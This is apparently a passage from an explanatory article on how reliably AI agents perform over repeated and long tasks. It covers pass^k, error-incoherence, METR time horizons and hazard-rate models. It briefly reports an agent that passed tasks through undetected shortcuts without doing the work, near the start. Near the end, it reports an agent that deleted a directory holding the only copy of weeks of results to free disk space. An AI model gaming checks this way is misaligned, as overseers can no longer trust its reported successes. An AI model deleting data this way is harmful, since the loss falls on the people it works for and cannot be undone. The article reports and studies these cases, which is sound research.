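An agent can also pass the same task repeatedly for the wrong reason. Sediqin and colleagues traced where each answer came from and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 10 of 21 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam without doing the required work. An agent that took the same undetected shortcut every time would have a perfect pass^k score.

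### Retries and the problems that stay unsolved

Differences between tasks also slow an agent's progress over repeated attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied data in which Pythia, a family of language models from 2023, made many attempts at 128 mathematics problems. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

On a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − θ)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted every problem separately and found the exponential fall they expected. When they averaged the success rate over the problems, however, its negative logarithm fell only as a power law, roughly a × k^(−b). (Once most problems are solved, this quantity is close to the unsolved share.)

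The average falls more slowly because a few problems with tiny success rates make up a growing share of the unsolved problems. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half of the problems and a 0.1% chance on the other half. After 100 attempts at each, about 45% of the problems are still unsolved. Someone who used the average chance of 5.05% for every problem would expect only 0.6% to be unsolved.

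The exponent b depends on how densely success rates cluster near zero. The rule is the one given earlier for mixtures of failure rates, with success and failure exchanged. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the converse also holds, so a power law in the average requires a density of this kind. They then forecast by fitting the distribution of single-attempt success rates and deriving the exponent from it. On synthetic data, this cut the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the averaged results.

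The forecast still depends on problems the model never solved during the test. Their success rates could be zero or just very small, so the shape of the fitted curve in that range is an assumption.

If a result can be checked easily and reliably, as a formal proof can, repeated attempts are useful even when few succeed. In most office work, someone has to notice that an attempt failed before asking for another, and failures in Thinkingbox often looked like successes. Across 12 models, 81% of failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made at least one change to the records.

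### The same mistake by many agents

Some failures recur across models as well as across attempts. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built 97 tasks from industrial quality-control projects, where an analysis is valid only if earlier checks have passed. They gave 13 agents three attempts at each task.

On 18 of the tasks, a check shows that a production process is unstable. The standard calculation of how well the process meets its specification is then invalid, so the agent has to use a different approach. Eleven of the 13 agents did not complete any of these tasks correctly three times in a row, and no agent did so on more than 2 of the 18.

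Successes were so rare that three in a row would be unlikely whether or not the failures had a common cause. The mistakes are better evidence of a common cause, because the agent went ahead with the invalid calculation in 216 of the 234 first attempts. The agents came from six providers, so a second model would have been a poor safeguard against the first one's mistake.

A single change of instructions can reduce a systematic failure more than repeated attempts could be expected to, but it can also introduce a new one. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that a justified early stop counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct decisions after a failed check rose from 23% to 79%. These figures cover all the failed checks in the benchmark, not only those in the 18 tasks. Its rate after a successful check fell from 82% to 67% because it stopped too often. DeepSeek-v4-pro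 did not improve after failed checks.

Under the automatic scoring, an agent fails as soon as it runs the invalid calculation, even if its report ignores the result. Experts reviewed a sample of the reports without knowing which model wrote them. They judged about 50% of the decisions after failed checks to be right, compared with 17% under the automatic scoring. The agents' conclusions were therefore wrong less consistently than their calculations.

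### Do errors become less consistent as tasks get harder?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated attempts to study whether AI failures look more like consistent pursuit of the wrong goal or like a series of unrelated blunders. They divided a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance's share of the total error. It is zero if the model always makes the same mistake, and one if its answers vary but their average is correct.

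The measure is easiest to interpret for a task that an agent either passes or fails. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is θ. The squared bias is then (1 − θ)², the variance is θ(1 − θ), and they add up to the failure rate, 1 − θ. Over many tasks, error-incoherence is

E[θ(1 − θ)] / E[1 − θ],

which is also the chance that a second attempt succeeds when the first has failed. For the Thinkingbox results, it is about 9% for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for Kimi-K3. By this measure, most of both models' error was systematic.

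Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about a model's attitudes to AI risks, such as being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. For programming, they applied the pass-or-fail calculation to each test a program had to pass. For multiple-choice questions, they used an equivalent based on the probabilities the model gave to each option.

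Errors were less consistent on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions in programming tasks. Yet giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for most of them. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that an attempt has gone wrong, rather than the cause of the inconsistency.

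Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy. Averaging answers from o4-mini made the variance fall in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world often can't use this remedy because it can't undo its earlier actions.

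The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. Their measurements support only the narrower claim that, on these tasks, the share of error due to scatter grew with the length of reasoning.

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so a higher value in a more capable model can mean that the model has lost most of its systematic errors, not that it has become more erratic. For example, if a model's success rate on a pass-or-fail task rises from 10% to 90%, its error-incoherence also rises from 10% to 90%, even though its squared bias falls from 0.81 to 0.01. This doesn't explain the comparison within questions, where accuracy was about the same in both halves.

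It is also difficult to infer an agent's goals from its errors. An agent that always mishandles a certain error message has a large bias but no goal of its own. An agent with a persistent unwanted goal, however, could pursue it by different means each time, and its answers would look scattered. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks were not meaningfully wrong. They worry that where an objective *is* wrong, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve, which is the case that people concerned about misaligned goals have in mind.

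For long-run survival, inconsistent errors are harder to remove by testing than consistent ones. One attempt reveals a task on which an agent always fails, but an agent that fails a task 1% of the time has an 82% chance of succeeding on all 20 of 20 attempts.

### One task repeated or a fresh task each time

Because success rates differ between tasks, repeated attempts at the same task are correlated. A high intraclass correlation makes an agent much more likely to get through many attempts at one task, but it doesn't change the chances of an agent that meets a new random task at every step. Each new task's success rate is drawn independently of the earlier ones, so the attempts are uncorrelated and the chance of n successes in a row is m^n, where m is the average success rate.

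The Thinkingbox results show how large the difference is:

| Model | 20 attempts at one random task | 20 fresh random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.6% | 0.002% |
| Kimi-K3 | 13.4% | 0.001% |

GPT-6 Astra is more than three times as likely as Kimi-K3 to succeed 20 times in a row on the same task. If each attempt is a new task, both are almost certain to fail at least once, and GPT-6 Astra is only slightly more likely to succeed every time, because its average success rate is slightly higher. As with the adversarial questions described earlier, GPT-6 Astra would still be almost certain to fail on one of the new tasks even if its behavior had no randomness.

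Real work can fall between the two cases. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of tasks and never fails on the others. Its chance of completing 1,000 attempts depends on how often the task changes:

| Pattern of work | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 task, 1,000 times | 99% |
| 10 tasks, 100 times each | 90.4% |
| 100 tasks, 10 times each | 36.6% |
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 0.004% |

An intraclass correlation measured on repeats is the same in all four rows, so it can't replace knowledge of the agent's work. In a benchmark, "the same task" means the same customer, request and database. That combination seldom recurs in an office, where each refund involves a new order. Fresh tasks are therefore the better starting assumption for most agents in use.

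Fresh tasks can still share a source of risk, such as the area of business they come from. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 82% of attempts at retail tasks but only 41% at the bank's support desk. If an operator picks one of the five areas at random and draws ten fresh tasks from it, Kimi-K3 has about a 3% chance of completing them all. If the ten tasks come from all five areas mixed together, the chance falls to about 0.4%, because the tasks no longer all share one area's difficulty.

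An operator can also improve the odds by giving an agent only the kinds of task it has passed repeatedly. If GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on its 231 perfect tasks is at the 0.4% limit calculated earlier, it has about a 92% chance of completing 20 random tasks from that group. If there were 1,000 different tasks that suited it equally well, its chance of completing them all would be only about 2%.

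## Long tasks: does an agent's failure rate stay constant?

The benchmarks above count each attempt at a task as one step, but a single attempt can be long. An agent building software makes many decisions, and a bad one can ruin the result. If every equal stretch of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the success rate would fall exponentially with task length. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI agents.

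### Measuring tasks by human time

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed experts on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

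To find the horizon, METR fits a *log-logistic* curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. Each step is therefore one minute of human work.

The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes people, not by how long an agent can work unaided. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task.

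### Ord's half-life

In his 2025 essay on half-lives, Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard per minute of human time. Its 50% horizon, T, is then its half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

If an agent's failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times T, where T is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of T, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth.

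Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across six agents, his curve fitted about as well as METR's with one free parameter instead of two, though he had not run a formal comparison. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

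The rule did worse on GPT-5. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) gives METR's time horizons for the model as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes.

### A hazard that falls with length

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton the month before had convinced him that the hazard falls, as Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton used a *Weibull curve*, the standard next step up from a constant hazard in survival analysis:

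S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape κ (kappa) determines how the hazard changes with t. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as t increases if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. At κ = 0.6, each doubling of t cuts the hazard by about a quarter.

Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower at every length, while κ had hardly changed. For a given 50% horizon, a lower κ means more success on very long tasks and less on very short ones.

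The table compares three curves with the same 50% horizon. The slope of 0.8 in the last column roughly reproduces GPT-5's two horizons.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/70 | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.002% | 2.5% |

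At ten times the horizon, the Weibull curve gives a success rate about 65 times that of a constant hazard. But both the Weibull and log-logistic curves still fall toward zero as tasks get longer, whereas survival levels off above zero when some systems have no flaw. A falling hazard of this kind would therefore not let an agent take on tasks of unlimited length.

With κ = 0.6, the horizon is much shorter for tasks that need high reliability. The 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, instead of 1/70. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, that is six seconds of human work instead of a minute and three quarters. Ord originally estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, if horizons kept doubling every seven months. With κ = 0.6, it would take about six years.

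Even these figures depend on which curve one extrapolates. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's log-logistic one, and Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to broken tasks, since even a perfect agent would score only 99% if one task in a hundred were broken.

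### Different tasks on one axis

Neither Ord nor Hamilton measured whether an agent's hazard changes during a run. METR's curve compares separate tasks of different lengths. A falling curve shows that agents complete eight-hour tasks less often than one-hour tasks, but it doesn't record whether an agent survived the first hour of an eight-hour task.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, a problem Ord had raised in his first essay. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. People might be better than agents at correcting mistakes, or the graph might have mixed people of different ability, each with a constant hazard. Ord added in a footnote that mixing easier and harder tasks could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents.

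The batch machine's hazard falls for the same reason, although no unit improves. This mechanism can produce METR's curve exactly. If every task has a constant hazard and the hazards follow an exponential distribution across tasks, the average success rate is 1/(1 + t/h). This is the log-logistic curve with β = 1, and also the hyperbolic curve that Sozou derived for delayed rewards.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a more general result. Suppose all tasks have a Weibull hazard with the same shape, k, but some tasks are harder than others by a constant factor. A log-logistic curve with slope β is then compatible with any k of at least β, and a fitted Weibull curve with shape κ with any k of at least κ. Hamilton's values of κ therefore allow a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed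 in difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53, below the 0.6 that Ord took as typical.

Ord found it convincing that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. But every model attempted much the same mixture of tasks, so the same bias would affect all of them. More data of this kind would make the estimates of κ more precise but would not remove the bias.

A slope above 1 would be more informative, because no mixture of constant hazards can produce one. Zhao estimates a slope of 1.11 for GPT-5, but the two horizons that METR published for the model imply about 0.8. The estimated slope for the same model can evidently be above or below 1, depending on the details of the fit.

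The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. METR's 30-minute tasks probably just happen to be little harder for AI than its 2-minute ones. That is far more likely than an agent's hazard rate falling almost to zero after 2 minutes and rising again after 30.

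METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. An error that multiplied all the times by the same factor would also leave κ unchanged, but an error that grew with task length would change it, and METR has had to estimate times most often for long tasks.

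### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can help separate the hazard within tasks from differences between tasks. If an agent's chance of completing a one-hour task is θ, its chance of succeeding in both of two runs is θ². Under a constant hazard, θ² is also its chance of completing an equally demanding two-hour task, because the second hour is as dangerous as the first. If the hazard rises during the task, the second hour is more dangerous, so θ² is instead the agent's chance of completing a task shorter than two hours.

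Zhao turns this into a formula. In the model above, a task of length t has success probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is its difficulty. Squaring that doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k). The relation holds for every value of Z, so it survives averaging over tasks:

chance of two successes at length t = chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t.

For a one-hour task, the equivalent length is 190 minutes if k is 0.6, 120 minutes if k is 1 and 85 minutes if k is 2.

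Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual runs. For a typical leading model, the equivalent length was about 79 minutes in the first release of the data and 86 minutes in the second, which points to a *rising* hazard. No model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard in any of the main analyses.

The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than those figures suggest. Runs that METR launched together may share a technical fault, which would make their results agree and the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from different batches. All five leading models in the first release still had intervals entirely on the rising side. In the second release, five leading models had enough such runs, and three of them had intervals entirely on the rising side. But when Zhao kept only the second release's tasks with measured human times, none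 of its ten leading models had such an interval. The two releases also share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

A more basic difficulty is interpreting the rising hazard, which Zhao's method infers from agreement between runs. An agent's runs often agree: METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always succeeded or always failed on each task, Zhao's formula would give an infinite k. A simpler explanation for the agreement is that some tasks contain something the agent can't do, as in the Thinkingbox results.

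Interpreting k as a change in the failure rate during a run requires assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task is like a one-hour task. This assumption can't be tested with METR's data, and an experiment with reasoning puzzles contradicts it. *seqBench* (2025) found that a model is much more likely to make an error at an early step, such as the fifth, when the whole problem has 80 steps rather than 20.

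Suppose an agent's risk of failure is a constant 1% per step in a 20-step problem and 4% per step in an 80-step problem. Its success rate would be 82% on the first and 4% on the second. Someone who fitted a Weibull curve to those two points would get a shape parameter of 2 and conclude that the hazard rises steeply during a run, although it is constant within each problem.

### What happens after a mistake

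Experiments that score every step avoid this problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell over the run.

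To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a history full of errors with more errors. Larger models were just as susceptible, but versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

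The hazard covers only the first failure, so self-conditioning, which requires an earlier error, cannot raise it. The relevant result is therefore the one for records with no errors. With those records, smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so their hazard rose, while models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect. The smaller models' decline came from the length of the record itself, and greater size largely removed it, at least over 100 turns of simple addition.

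If errors are not fatal, an agent's chance of completing a task depends heavily on what happens after the first one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs of agents on software, computer-use and science tasks, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. Agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In the software and computer-use runs, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

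That ratio doesn't prove that one error causes the next. The batch machine is also 11 times as likely to fail after a failure as after a success, even though its steps don't affect each other. Agents likewise make more errors on hard tasks, so an error is partly a sign that the task is hard.

Comparisons within a task provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues cite repeated runs of Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. With the model and task held fixed, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual path if the previous call had done so. Together with Sinha and colleagues' rewritten records, this is evidence that errors make later errors more likely. Task difficulty still explains part of the pattern. Wang and colleagues note that one method of predicting failure worked when comparing runs of different tasks, but early in a run it was barely able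 to predict which attempts at the *same* task would fail.

Recovery also depends on the agent's environment. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered because feedback from the environment exposed them. Computer-use agents more often noticed a mistake but remained stuck. A task can also be scored as a success when the agent has caused damage that nobody can repair. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find, and completed its task. The directory held the only copy of weeks of experimental results, but the benchmark recorded a success. METR's curves measure failure to complete tasks, so they give no direct estimate of how often an agent does something irreversible.

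Engineers can also keep earlier errors out of later steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that gives each move of a disk puzzle to a separate agent. The error rate per move stayed stable as more disks made the puzzle longer. The rate must also be very low. A 50% chance of making a million correct moves requires an error rate below about seven in ten million, so the system has to catch nearly all of its errors before they take effect. Still, the stable rate shows that the hazard doesn't have to rise when language models do long tasks, at least when the work divides neatly into known steps.

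### Tasks of a day or more

The data are thinnest for the longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set contained few tasks of that length, and their human completion times were more often estimated than measured. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. At these lengths, nobody can tell whether the hazard keeps falling or becomes constant.

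*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make the newest models' horizons easier to estimate, but they can't show how the hazard changes during a run if each task still has only one length. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several points, so that the one-hour version is the first hour of the eight-hour version. Researchers could then insert errors on purpose and measure how often the agent recovers.
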